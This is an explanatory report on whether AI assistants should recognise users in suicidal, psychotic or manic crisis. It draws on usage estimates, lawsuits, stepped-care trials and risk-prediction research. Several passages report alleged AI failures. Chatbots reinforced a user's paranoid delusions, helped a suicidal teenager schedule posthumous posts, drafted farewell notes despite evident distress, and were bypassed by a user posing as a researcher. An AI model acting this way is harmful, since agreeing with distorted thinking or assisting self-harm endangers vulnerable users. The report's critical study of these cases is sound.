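# Should a general AI assistant recognise when a user is in crisis and change its behaviour?

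## What is a crisis state, and what can an assistant do about one?

A general assistant is an AI chatbot that a company offers for any task, and it is neither built nor regulated as a health service. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. People use them for homework, code, tax questions and recipes, but some people also write to them about wanting to die, hearing voices, or a discovery so important that they have not slept for four days. A mental health service expects such messages and has staff and procedures for them, whereas a general assistant receives them among ordinary requests, often from someone who was asking about a cover letter ten minutes earlier. The companies already train their assistants to notice these users and treat them differently to some extent, so the disagreement is about how far an assistant should go and how sure it should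 first be that the user is in crisis.

### What counts as a crisis

A crisis state is a present condition in which a person may soon come to serious harm. Examples include suicidal intent, psychosis (losing touch with reality, for instance through delusions) and mania (days of abnormally high energy, little sleep and poor judgement). *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), a test of how five language models handle crises, distinguishes a crisis, which is acute and may need urgent support, from a diagnosis, which rests on structured criteria and a pattern of symptoms over a longer period. Someone with bipolar disorder who has been stable for ten years and wants help with a spreadsheet is not in crisis, while someone who has never seen a psychiatrist may be. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI,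 cites figures indicating that more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, so an assistant that watched only for declared diagnoses would miss many people in crisis.

What counts as a crisis is partly a choice. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recognise six kinds (thoughts of suicide, self-injury, acute anxiety or panic, thoughts of hurting others, substance misuse or withdrawal, and dangerous risk-taking) and use another label for messages that show none. Their scheme has no separate category for psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists psychosis and mania alongside suicide and self-harm, because the company regards them as relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Whether a panic attack counts as a crisis is debatable, since it is terrifying but seldom leads to serious harm by itself.

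Ordinary sadness, such as grief, loneliness or a bad week, can hurt a great deal without putting anyone in danger soon, but no sharp border separates it from a crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a spectrum that runs from self-injury without any wish to die, through a passive wish to be dead, to active thoughts, planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. An assistant that assessed a user only at the first message would miss these changes.

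A nurse preparing a lecture, a novelist, a historian and a father worried about his daughter may all mention suicide many times without being in crisis, though the father may need urgent advice on her behalf. People who are in crisis can also make requests that look harmless. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. According to Axios' *Study* of August 2026, it found most models too willing to help with suicide-themed fiction and farewell notes, even where the user's distress should have been apparent. Some users hide their distress deliberately. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards during a period of active suicidal thoughts by posing as a student doing research. An assistant can therefore tell very little from the wording of one request, and the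 rest of the conversation is often the only other evidence it has.

### How many people

OpenAI published the most quoted estimates in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* cites 800 million weekly users, which would make the groups roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

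Both numbers include users the detector flagged wrongly and leave out those it missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful fraction of the real cases, and that because these cases are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the result considerably. The announcement gives no error rates for the detector, so readers cannot tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low. The restriction to explicit indicators suggests it is too low, since people who only hint at a plan are left out, but false positives raise the figure.

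Newer shares are hard to find. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the October 2025 share, multiplying it by 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. The rise from 1.2 million comes from a larger user base, not a new measurement. Surveys avoid the detector problem but measure something broader. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers reported getting emotional support from a chatbot, which could mean support after a bad day at school as well as in a crisis.

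ABC7 News reported, based on the same OpenAI announcement, that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. OpenAI had tested the model on more than 1,000 suicide and self-harm conversations, picked because they were likely to go wrong, and 91% of its answers complied with everything the company wants from an answer, including helplines. The 9% therefore covers any kind of non-compliance in these difficult conversations, and doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

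### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, a general assistant she had used as a therapist. She had told it that she was suicidal. NPR reported that her parents, her best friend and her human therapist had not known. ChatGPT had recommended 988, the American suicide and crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people, though the conversations can't establish whether it did.

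Her parents chose not to sue, but others did. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, who was 16, brought a wrongful death case against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's argument that the company could already identify and stop dangerous conversations, redirect users to help and flag messages for human review, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but did not apply it to conversations about self-harm. In November lawyers filed seven more suits, for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). In December the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid beliefs before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025).

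More lawsuits have followed. A San Francisco judge had coordinated 13 of them by February 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December 2026 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute in those cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI maintains that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability. Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October eight more state attorneys general announced suits, mainly alleging that OpenAI had made unfounded safety claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

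These complaints are limited evidence because they are allegations, and plaintiffs' lawyers naturally quote the worst exchanges. With perhaps a million users a week showing signs of suicidal intent, some would die whatever the assistant wrote, so a death after long conversations does not prove that the conversations caused it. But several of the cases also make the narrower claim that the user made the danger plain and the assistant carried on, which can be checked against chat logs. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Ending a conversation and alerting emergency services are very different responses, but both require some part of the system to have recognised the danger.

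### Where recognition can happen

The model that writes the answer can also recognise a crisis. OpenAI writes detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and what a good or bad reply would be, and trains the model to give good ones. This method produces no separate signal that a user is in crisis, so the recognition shows only in the reply. The model can draw on the conversation and respond to shades of meaning. However, the same training that makes a model pleasant to talk to also inclines it to agree with people, including people whose thinking has gone badly wrong. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly acknowledged trouble maintaining safety over the course of a conversation.

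The alternative is a classifier, a separate and usually small model that reads the conversation and flags it when it fits a category. It writes nothing to the user, but its flag triggers another part of the product. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm brings up a banner with crisis resources. Meta gives developers a classifier called Llama Guard and lets them decide whether to block anything. A company can set a classifier's threshold, count its flags and check them against cases that clinicians have labelled, all of which is harder when the judgement is only implied by the assistant's reply. But a flag alone carries little of the context that would help someone decide what to do next. Companies can also combine classifiers with training, as Anthropic told Axios it does.

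In either place, much depends on whether the system can use a single message, a whole conversation, several sessions or the history of an account. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that past attempts and past self-harm are the most reliable indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to that history.

### What an assistant can do

The possible responses differ in how much they do to the user without asking. From least to most intrusive, they are a changed tone or a direct question, a helpline notice, routing, limiting, notice to a chosen contact, and a call to emergency services. An assistant can combine them.

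An assistant may change its answer only by using slower, plainer and warmer prose. In an example OpenAI published, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously, tells him clearly that no aircraft can do this, offers a short calming exercise, suggests people he could talk to and asks which part frightens him most. An assistant can go further by asking a direct question. Crisis lines use QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), in which ordinary people learn to ask someone outright whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, and then to steer them towards help. Saltz and Leibowicz report one participant's suggestion that chatbots might fill that role, as gatekeepers to care rather than a substitute for it.

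A helpline notice gives the user a number, but the user must make the call. The companies agree on this response more than any other, but Rottenberg's case shows its limit. Saltz and Leibowicz add that such a referral is not a safety plan, the written document in which a clinician and patient list warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

Routing passes the message or conversation to a different model or response procedure, as OpenAI does when it moves sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. The user may notice little. Limiting is more noticeable, because the assistant withholds some help that it would give to another user. Mathias Habib's family alleges that ChatGPT helped him schedule social media posts to go out after his death, a task that would be routine for almost anyone else. In the most extreme form of limiting, the assistant stops talking altogether. Saltz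 and Leibowicz summarise Google's policy for Gemini as redirecting a user to crisis resources, without continuing the conversation, when a prompt is very likely to concern self-harm. They warn that cutting someone off in this way can itself do harm.

Escalation means bringing in another person, such as a helpline counsellor, a relative or an emergency crew. ChatGPT's version for teenagers can alert a parent who has linked an account, but it does not do so reliably. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts. A call to emergency services takes the decision away from the user. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that made such calls over suicide or self-harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that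 it might refer threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Emergency calls could also discourage users from disclosing suicidal thoughts, which some people hide because they fear forced hospitalisation.

Experts do not fully agree on which response is right, even when they judge text alone. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular model responses were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other in 71 to 77% of cases.

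### Ways of being wrong

Triage is sorting people by how urgently they need help and what kind of help they need. The terms for its errors come from medicine and apply to chatbots with little change. The last four rows below use a hypothetical classifier that reads 1,000 conversations, 50 of them from people in crisis. It flags 135 conversations, of which 40 are real cases.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
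|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Judging a case less urgent than it is | A man who intends to end his life tonight gets advice on sleeping better |
| Over-triage | Judging a case more urgent than it is | A novelist drafting a funeral scene gets a visit from the police |
| Base rate | How common the condition is in the tested group | 50 of 1,000 conversations, or 5% |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that a test flags | 40 of the 50 people in crisis, or 80% |
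| Specificity | The share of non-cases that a test leaves unflagged | 855 of the 950 others, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged people who are true cases | 40 of the 135 flagged, or about 30% |

A developer can usually raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold for a flag, but this reduces specificity. Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. OpenAI compares detecting crises to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The harm from a false flag depends on what the assistant does next. If it only becomes a little gentler, a wrongly flagged novelist loses almost nothing, and a developer can accept fairly frequent errors. The same error rate would be very hard to defend if the assistant called the police.

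## What does stepped care show about matching help to need?

An assistant's possible responses can be roughly ordered by intensity, from a gentler tone to a call to emergency services. Mental health treatments also vary in intensity, and services have two main ways of deciding which level a person should get. In stepped care, most people start with the least intensive suitable treatment, and services monitor them and move them up if they do not improve. In stratified care, services use people's characteristics to predict what level of treatment they need and assign them to it at the start.

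Researchers have tested both in randomised trials of treatment for common disorders, mainly depression and anxiety, over weeks or months. The trials did not cover acute crises, and several excluded people in crisis. They are therefore indirect evidence about chatbots, but they do show what a system needs before it can safely begin with light help.

### Starting light and moving up

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, runs stepped care on a national scale. New patients first have an assessment. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) describes four services in northern England where this is a telephone interview of about 40 minutes on the person's problems, history, circumstances and goals. Most patients then begin a low-intensity treatment, such as guided self-help, a group, or a computerised course with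 telephone support. They get up to eight half-hour sessions with a practitioner trained specifically in low-intensity treatment. High-intensity treatment is up to 20 one-hour sessions of psychotherapy, often cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going.

Some patients skip the first step. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2024) recommends starting with high-intensity treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder and social anxiety, because the evidence for lower-intensity treatment is not strong.

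At every session the patient fills in two short questionnaires, one on depression and one on anxiety. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, has nine questions about symptoms over the past two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 27. According to NHS England's *Service standards*, this routine yields outcome data on more than 98% of people who have a course of treatment, because even someone who stops coming has a last recorded score. Therapists use the scores to decide with the patient whether a different step is needed, and to identify issues for the next session, including suicidal thoughts.

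Some trials replace that judgement with a fixed rule. *Stepping Up* (Nicholas, Ringland and colleagues, 2019) followed 151 Americans with depression who began an online CBT course with a weekly coaching call. The researchers offered participants hour-long telephone therapy sessions if their PHQ-9 score stayed above 16 for two consecutive weeks between weeks 4 and 8, above 12 between weeks 9 and 13, or above 8 after that. The cutoff fell over time, so people with milder symptoms could qualify later in the course. Thirty-six people met the rule, and all of them accepted the offer.

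Researchers call stepped care self-correcting because staff systematically monitor the results of treatment and change it if it is not bringing significant improvement (Seekles, van Straten and colleagues, 2011, *Stepped care treatment for depression and anxiety in primary care*). The assessor does not need to know in advance who will recover with a workbook and who will need a psychotherapist. If the first treatment is too weak, the patient's scores stay high and the patient moves to a more intensive one, having lost some weeks.

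Stepped care can correct a poor match only for people who stay in the programme. Seekles and colleagues offered 60 patients in Dutch general practices a four-step programme with a check every eight weeks. Of the 44 who began guided self-help, four recovered, 17 moved on to the next step and 23, more than half, left before the programme could adjust their care. Some of those 23 felt better, while others were disappointed in the care or wanted to see somebody in person.

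### Is it better than ordinary care?

The most cited summary is *Stepped care treatment delivery for depression* (van Straten, Hill and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of ten trials with 4,580 patients. After six months, the average patient in stepped care was less depressed than the average patient in usual care by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.48). The effect is modest but useful for a system meant to save therapists' time.

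There are two problems with reading it as support for starting with light treatment. The first is that many people in the control groups probably got very little treatment. The researchers in these trials mostly found their patients by sending out screening questionnaires, and few reported telling the family doctors of people in the control groups that their patients were depressed. Van Straten and colleagues wrote that they had shown stepped care "is better than doing nothing".

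Only two of the ten pooled trials used steps of rising intensity. The other eight let patients switch or add treatments, such as medication and a short course of problem-solving therapy, without starting with the lightest. Those eight had a pooled effect of 0.41, while the two with rising steps had an effect of 0.07, which is close to zero. Van Straten and colleagues think it is premature to conclude that matching beats stepping, because two trials are very few and much of the gap comes from one unusually successful trial in Chile. They also point to two prevention trials, not included in the pooled figure, in which steps of rising intensity roughly halved the number of new cases.

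Later evidence is broader but does not settle the question. *Effectiveness of stepped care for mental health disorders* (Jeitani, Fahey and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten existing reviews, which together cover 38 primary studies. Patients in stepped care were about one and a half times as likely to respond to treatment for depression within three to six months (a risk ratio of 1.52), and the figure for remission was similar. Results varied a great deal between studies, as one would expect when "stepped care" covers such different programmes, so the average is a poor guide to how well any particular programme works.

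The advantage disappears among young people. *Effectiveness of Stepped Care Psychological Interventions in Children and Adolescents*, a meta-analysis in preprint, reports large improvements between the start and end of treatment (d = 1.22), but almost no difference from control groups (d = 0.09, with an interval from -0.13 to 0.31). The first figure includes patients who would have recovered anyway, so the comparison with controls is the better measure of the treatment's effect. Some control groups received intensive treatment, so matching them is a better result than it may appear, and stepped care cost significantly less. About 46% of the young patients moved on from the first step. Most of the programmes also started with fairly intensive treatment and made little use of self-directed help, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the first step were software.

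Van Straten and colleagues had called for a trial comparing stepped care with intensive therapy for everyone. Nicholas and colleagues took their data from a trial of this kind, in which 312 people got either the online course, with the option of moving up to more intensive treatment, or telephone therapy from the start. Stepped care was no worse than telephone therapy and cost about as much. The similar cost weakens the usual reason for preferring stepped care, although it would still free therapists' time where that is scarce.

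### Predicting who needs more

If some patients will predictably fail on the first step, it seems wasteful to make them try it before offering something better. This is the argument for stratified care, which Delgadillo and colleagues tested in the trial whose assessments appear above. They randomly assigned 30 clinicians at the four services to stratified or stepped care, 15 to each. The clinicians assessed patients in the usual way, and 951 of those patients went on to treatment, 583 under stratified care and 368 under stepped care.

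Clinicians in both groups entered the same information into a computer application: scores for depression, anxiety, impairment in daily life and personality traits, along with employment status and ethnicity. In the stratified group, the application used an algorithm the researchers had developed on earlier patients' data to estimate the probability that the patient's symptoms would remit after treatment. It classed patients with a better outlook as standard cases and recommended low-intensity treatment, with the option of moving up later, while it classed those with a poorer outlook as complex and recommended high-intensity treatment at once. A separate rule sent people with certain diagnoses, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, to high-intensity treatment whatever their outlook. The clinician discussed the recommendation with the patient before they decided, and the final decision matched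 it in 90% of cases. Clinicians in the stepped care group never saw a recommendation, and their decisions agreed with the algorithm little more often than chance would predict.

The main outcome was recovery from depression, defined as a PHQ-9 score below 10 at the last session and an improvement of at least six points. Among patients who were clinically depressed at the start, 52.3% recovered under stratified care and 45.1% under stepped care, or roughly one extra recovery for every 14 patients. The odds ratio of 1.40 was statistically significant, but the lower end of its confidence interval (1.04 to 1.87) is close to no effect. Anxiety improved slightly more under stratified care, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

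Stratified care cost an extra £104.50 per patient. There is a 50% chance that it is worth the money if a health service would pay £1,320 for each additional patient who reliably improves, and a 90% chance if it would pay £3,050.

Whether matching produced the benefit is much less clear. Under stratified care 57% of patients received high-intensity treatment at some point, against 29% under stepped care, and services that give more people intensive therapy tend to have better results anyway. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the larger quantity of therapy may explain their effect. The results by type of patient fit this explanation. They had expected complex cases to gain most, because the algorithm was meant to spare these patients an inadequate first step. Complex cases recovered slightly more often (39.4% against 33.8%), but the difference was not significant, whereas the gain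 among standard cases was (58.3% against 48.3%). About 286 patients in the stratified group started on high-intensity treatment and only 160 were complex, so at least 126 standard cases must have started there too, because of their diagnosis or a decision to depart from the recommendation. A trial that gave both groups the same amount of intensive therapy, and varied only who received it, would separate the two explanations.

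The design has other weaknesses. Patients reported their own symptoms, and nobody confirmed diagnoses with a formal interview. The final score came from each person's last session, which was later on average for the stratified group because more of them were in long treatments. The researchers did not follow patients after that session. About 95% of the participants were white.

Services can also combine prediction with correction. Härter, Watzke and colleagues (2018), in *Guideline-based stepped and collaborative care for patients with depression*, ran a trial with 737 patients in Hamburg. Family doctors and patients chose a starting level together, based on severity and preference, from options ranging from active monitoring to hospital care. Staff then repeated the PHQ-9 at set intervals and recommended a higher level if the score had not improved by at least 20%. After a year, these patients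 had improved by 2.4 points more than patients in usual care (d = 0.45). The doctors had also received training, a referral network and an online system showing which therapists had room, and we cannot tell from the trial how much each part contributed to the effect. About 40% of patients did not return the final questionnaire.

### Sorting by need at the entrance

Australia has a national tool, the Initial Assessment and Referral Decision Support Tool, to help decide which level of care a person should start with. A health worker rates the person on eight domains, including symptoms, risk of harm, daily functioning, earlier treatment and family support. The tool then recommends one of five levels, from self-management (Level 1) to acute and specialist community services (Level 5). The worker can accept the recommendation or assign another level.

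*Initial Assessment and Referral Decision Support Tool (IAR-DST) Validity Study* (Dann, Vatter and Maguire, 2025) evaluated the tool for the Australian government. In 44,658 national records, workers kept the recommended level of care 89% of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same person usually supplied the ratings and then judged the result, so agreement was to be expected. In a harder test, an intake officer without clinical training interviewed 100 volunteers and completed the tool, and a clinical psychologist completed it again separately after listening to the recordings. For the 99 usable recordings, the two sets of ratings led to the same level 46.5% of the time. The psychologist's ratings led to a higher level in 39.4% of cases and a lower one in 14.1%. If the psychologist was right, the intake officer's ratings placed about four people in ten at too low a level,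 but the study had no independent standard for checking which ratings were right.

The two raters agreed most about harm, which includes suicidal thoughts, self-harm and neglect. Agreement was 0.67 for harm, 0.40 for symptoms and 0.28 for family support, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is mildly encouraging for building a system that recognises danger, because people seem to judge danger more consistently than vaguer parts of need. But the raters had a structured interview of 15 to 20 minutes, with direct questions about harm. Agreeing on a rating is also far easier than predicting a suicide, and risk scores predict suicide poorly.

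After the rating, workers moved almost half of the Level 1 recommendations up and nearly a third of the Level 5 recommendations down, which shifted people towards the middle levels. In one region they moved every Level 2 recommendation down to Level 1, and 91% of Level 3 recommendations down to Level 1 or 2. Dann and colleagues suspect that workers there were choosing whichever level would give people access to an available service. More than 60% of the clinicians they surveyed who make referrals said that the tool rarely or never helped them decide where to send someone. Patients liked the interview far more than the doctors liked the tool, and 98 of the 100 volunteers felt listened to. Nobody has yet tested whether people who get the level that the tool recommends recover better than they otherwise would.

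### What an assistant can borrow

The results from Nicholas and colleagues suggest that light digital help is often enough for depression, since 115 of their 151 participants never met the rule for moving up to the next step of care. Those participants took a structured course, had a weekly call of 10 to 15 minutes from a therapist or trainee therapist, and were paid to complete assessments. A general assistant looks like a natural first step because it answers at any hour, has no waiting list and costs the user little or nothing, but someone who types about a bad night into a chatbot has none of those supports. The study supports light help that a person monitors, which is much more than most assistants provide.

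Checking patients' progress also makes it defensible to start with light help. An assistant rarely asks a user the same questions at fixed intervals, so it usually can't compare the user's score with last month's. If a user stops writing, the company can't tell whether he recovered, gave up on the chatbot or died. The Dutch trial also had patients who stopped responding, but a nurse could phone them and ask.

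Some users talk to an assistant often enough for it to track how they are doing, as Sophie Rottenberg did with ChatGPT. An English therapist who saw a patient that often would have had a long run of scores showing whether she was getting worse. An assistant could technically offer the PHQ-9 every fortnight and keep the results. Users would have to agree both to the questionnaire and to a company holding the record, and many who came for help with a cover letter would reasonably refuse. It would also do little for someone who never comes back.

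Stepped care also needs somewhere to send people who need more help. In the American trial, the online coach became the telephone therapist, so patients who moved up had longer calls with someone they already knew. Seekles and colleagues arranged in advance for their patients to skip the waiting list for specialist care. In England, national guidance suggests that about 65% of the therapists in a talking-therapy service should be high-intensity ones, so even a service that starts most people on low-intensity treatment keeps most of its therapists for the higher step. An AI assistant can usually offer only a helpline number.

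This limits how finely it is worth judging need. The Australian workers had five levels of care to choose from, but fewer were available in practice, so they adjusted their ratings to fit. If an assistant can only carry on as normal or show a helpline notice, sorting users into five levels of need is no more useful than sorting them into two. A company that wants its assistant to make finer distinctions also has to build different responses to match them.

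Without follow-up, an assistant is in practice closer to stratified care than to stepped care. It has to decide from the information it has now, and there is little evidence that this can be done well at the outset. Delgadillo and colleagues had an interview and several validated questionnaires for every patient, and still could not show that matching itself helped. Nicholas and colleagues looked for predictors of who needed to move up to a higher step and found only two weak ones, more severe depression at the start and a preference for telephone therapy. A chatbot conversation may contain less information than either team had, or much more if the user has been confiding in the chatbot for months, but that information is not in a validated form.

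Within a single conversation, though, an assistant can correct itself faster than a clinic can, because it can ask a direct question and change its response seconds later based on the answer. A sensible design might start with the mildest response that fits and go further if the user's replies become more worrying. This follows the logic of stepped care, but none of these trials tested anything like it, and an approach that works over months might not work over minutes.

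The case for starting with light treatment also depends on delay doing little harm. Someone with moderate depression may lose eight weeks to a workbook that does not help, but the same error with someone who is about to attempt suicide may be impossible to correct, and no questionnaire about the past fortnight will catch it in time. The people who run stepped care therefore do not start such patients on the bottom step. The English services in Delgadillo and colleagues' trial did not accept people with acute suicidal risk, psychosis or bipolar disorder. Seekles and colleagues excluded people with prominent suicidal thoughts, and Nicholas and colleagues excluded anyone with current suicidal thoughts. The principle of starting light therefore applies to the people who remain after an assessor has identified those in danger, whereas a general assistant takes everyone and has to identify those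 in danger while it is already answering.

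## How well can clinicians and risk tools tell who is in danger?

The stepped-care trials could start people on light treatment because an assessor had first excluded those in danger. Recognising a crisis that someone is expressing now, as when a user writes that he intends to end his life tonight, mostly requires understanding him and asking the right questions. Predicting who will attempt suicide in the coming months is much harder, because some people who will make an attempt show no sign of it today, and many people in despair never make one.

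Judging whether someone is in crisis now is easy to confuse with predicting whether they will come to harm later, because clinicians call both risk assessment. A clinician can check a judgement about the present by interviewing the person, but can check a prediction only by waiting to see what happens. Most of the research concerns prediction and finds that predictions are poor. This does not show that a current crisis is impossible to recognise. The main reviews cover only suicide and self-harm, so they provide little evidence about psychosis or mania.

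### Fifty years of prediction

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 3,428 results from 365 studies that followed people over time. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, no category of risk factor was much more accurate than the others, and accuracy had not improved in 50 years.

Most of those studies tested one risk factor at a time. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) object that no competent clinician would do this, and they describe a meta-analysis by Large and colleagues of 37 studies that used at least two pieces of information to identify high-risk psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9% of the others. The high-risk label was therefore informative, but about 95% of the people who received it did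 not die by suicide, and 44% of those who did had not received it.

A strong risk factor can still be a poor predictor. One question on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire asks about thoughts of being dead or of self-harm. Teismann and colleagues cite a study that followed more than 80,000 people who had answered it. About 10 in 3,000 of those who reported such thoughts nearly every day died by suicide during the study, compared with about 1 in 3,000 of those who reported none. Their risk was ten times as high, but 99.7% of the people with near-daily thoughts did not die by suicide during the study.

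Clinicians who have met the patient do not do much better. In another meta-analysis that Teismann and colleagues describe, practitioners had judged that 70% of the patients who later injured themselves after leaving hospital were not at risk. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (2022), Nock, Millner and colleagues asked emergency clinicians in Boston to estimate how likely each psychiatric patient was to attempt suicide within one month and within six. The researchers scored the estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to make an attempt was rated as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The clinicians scored 0.67 for one month and 0.60 for six. A model using only the patients' answers to a tablet questionnaire that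 took about 25 minutes scored 0.76 and 0.77.

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a much larger study, which covered 89,957 patients at a Massachusetts hospital group. Clinicians' ratings had an AUC of 0.77 in outpatient clinics but only 0.60 in emergency departments, where the decisions are most urgent. A machine-learning model given all 87 items that clinicians had recorded during the assessment reached 0.87 and 0.76, respectively. The clinicians had evidently collected useful information that their overall ratings did not fully reflect.

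### Does machine learning solve the problem?

Franklin and colleagues recommended a shift to machine learning, and many teams have since tried it on health records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models ranked people well by risk, with overall accuracy scores of at least 0.80. But for most models, no more than 1% of the people flagged as at risk died by suicide.

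The newest meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms flagged about 45% of the people who later harmed themselves or died, and left 93 to 95% of the others unflagged. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who went on to have the predicted outcome, was 6% for suicide and about 17% for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms do no better than the old paper scales and are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

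Sensitivity was much higher, at 82%, in studies that compared people known to have harmed themselves with selected controls. This design tends to exaggerate accuracy. It can also inflate the positive predictive value, because researchers choose the proportion of cases and often set it at half, far higher than in a real clinic. The same caution applies when a company tests a crisis detector on equal numbers of crisis and ordinary conversations.

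A model can rank people well by risk and still be wrong about most of those it flags. In the Massachusetts study, the model ranked patients clearly better than the clinicians did, but Spittal and colleagues' analysis found that only 2.2% of the assessments it flagged preceded a suicide attempt within 180 days.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review of 167 models. They found that the few models that had been tested on other data usually ranked people by risk about as well as heart disease models do. They identified five with good results on new patients and concluded that blanket criticism of such models is "not evidence-based". They argue that services must allocate scarce treatment somehow, and that the usual alternative to a model is a clinician's unaided judgement, which the Boston results suggest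 is worse.

Their findings also show that the field is immature. Only 14 of the 167 models had been tested on outside data, and all 167 had a high risk of bias. Two of the five favoured models overestimated the risk of death among the highest-scoring patients, by as much as two to four times at the very top.

The two camps disagree partly because they want different things from a model. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon et al., 2018) found that the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later attempts, which would help a service decide where to send extra staff. But among the patients in that top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. Those rates might justify phoning all of these patients, but could not justify admitting them all to hospital.

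### The arithmetic of rare conditions

This formula gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The fraction divides the share of all people whom the test flags correctly by the share it flags at all. When a condition is rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones.

Suppose an assistant has a million weekly users, and 1,500 of them are in explicit crisis, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 1,425 of them and misses 75. The share of its flags that are correct then depends almost entirely on its specificity.

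| Specificity | Users flagged correctly | Users flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,425 | 49,925 | 2.8% |
| 99% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| 99.9% | 1,425 | about 999 | about 59% |
| 99.99% | 1,425 | about 100 | about 93% |

At 99% specificity, the detector classifies about 99% of all users correctly, but about seven in every eight of its flags are wrong. With 900 million weekly users, it would wrongly flag about nine million people a week. Raising sensitivity to 100% would add only 75 correct flags per million users. Cutting false positives by a factor of ten would raise the share of correct flags from about one in eight to more than half.

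These specificities are per user per week, but a classifier may check every message separately. With 99.9% specificity per message and independent errors, someone who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have almost a 5% chance of at least one false flag. In practice errors cluster, because a novelist writing about suicide triggers the same mistake repeatedly and a programmer may never trigger it. A developer who reports specificity should say whether it applies to messages, conversations or users.

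Predicting suicide produces a larger share of false alarms than detecting suicidal talk, because suicide is much rarer. Spittal and colleagues calculate that if an algorithm about as good as the best in their pooled results were applied to the general population, 0.1% of the people it flagged as likely to die by suicide within a year would do so.

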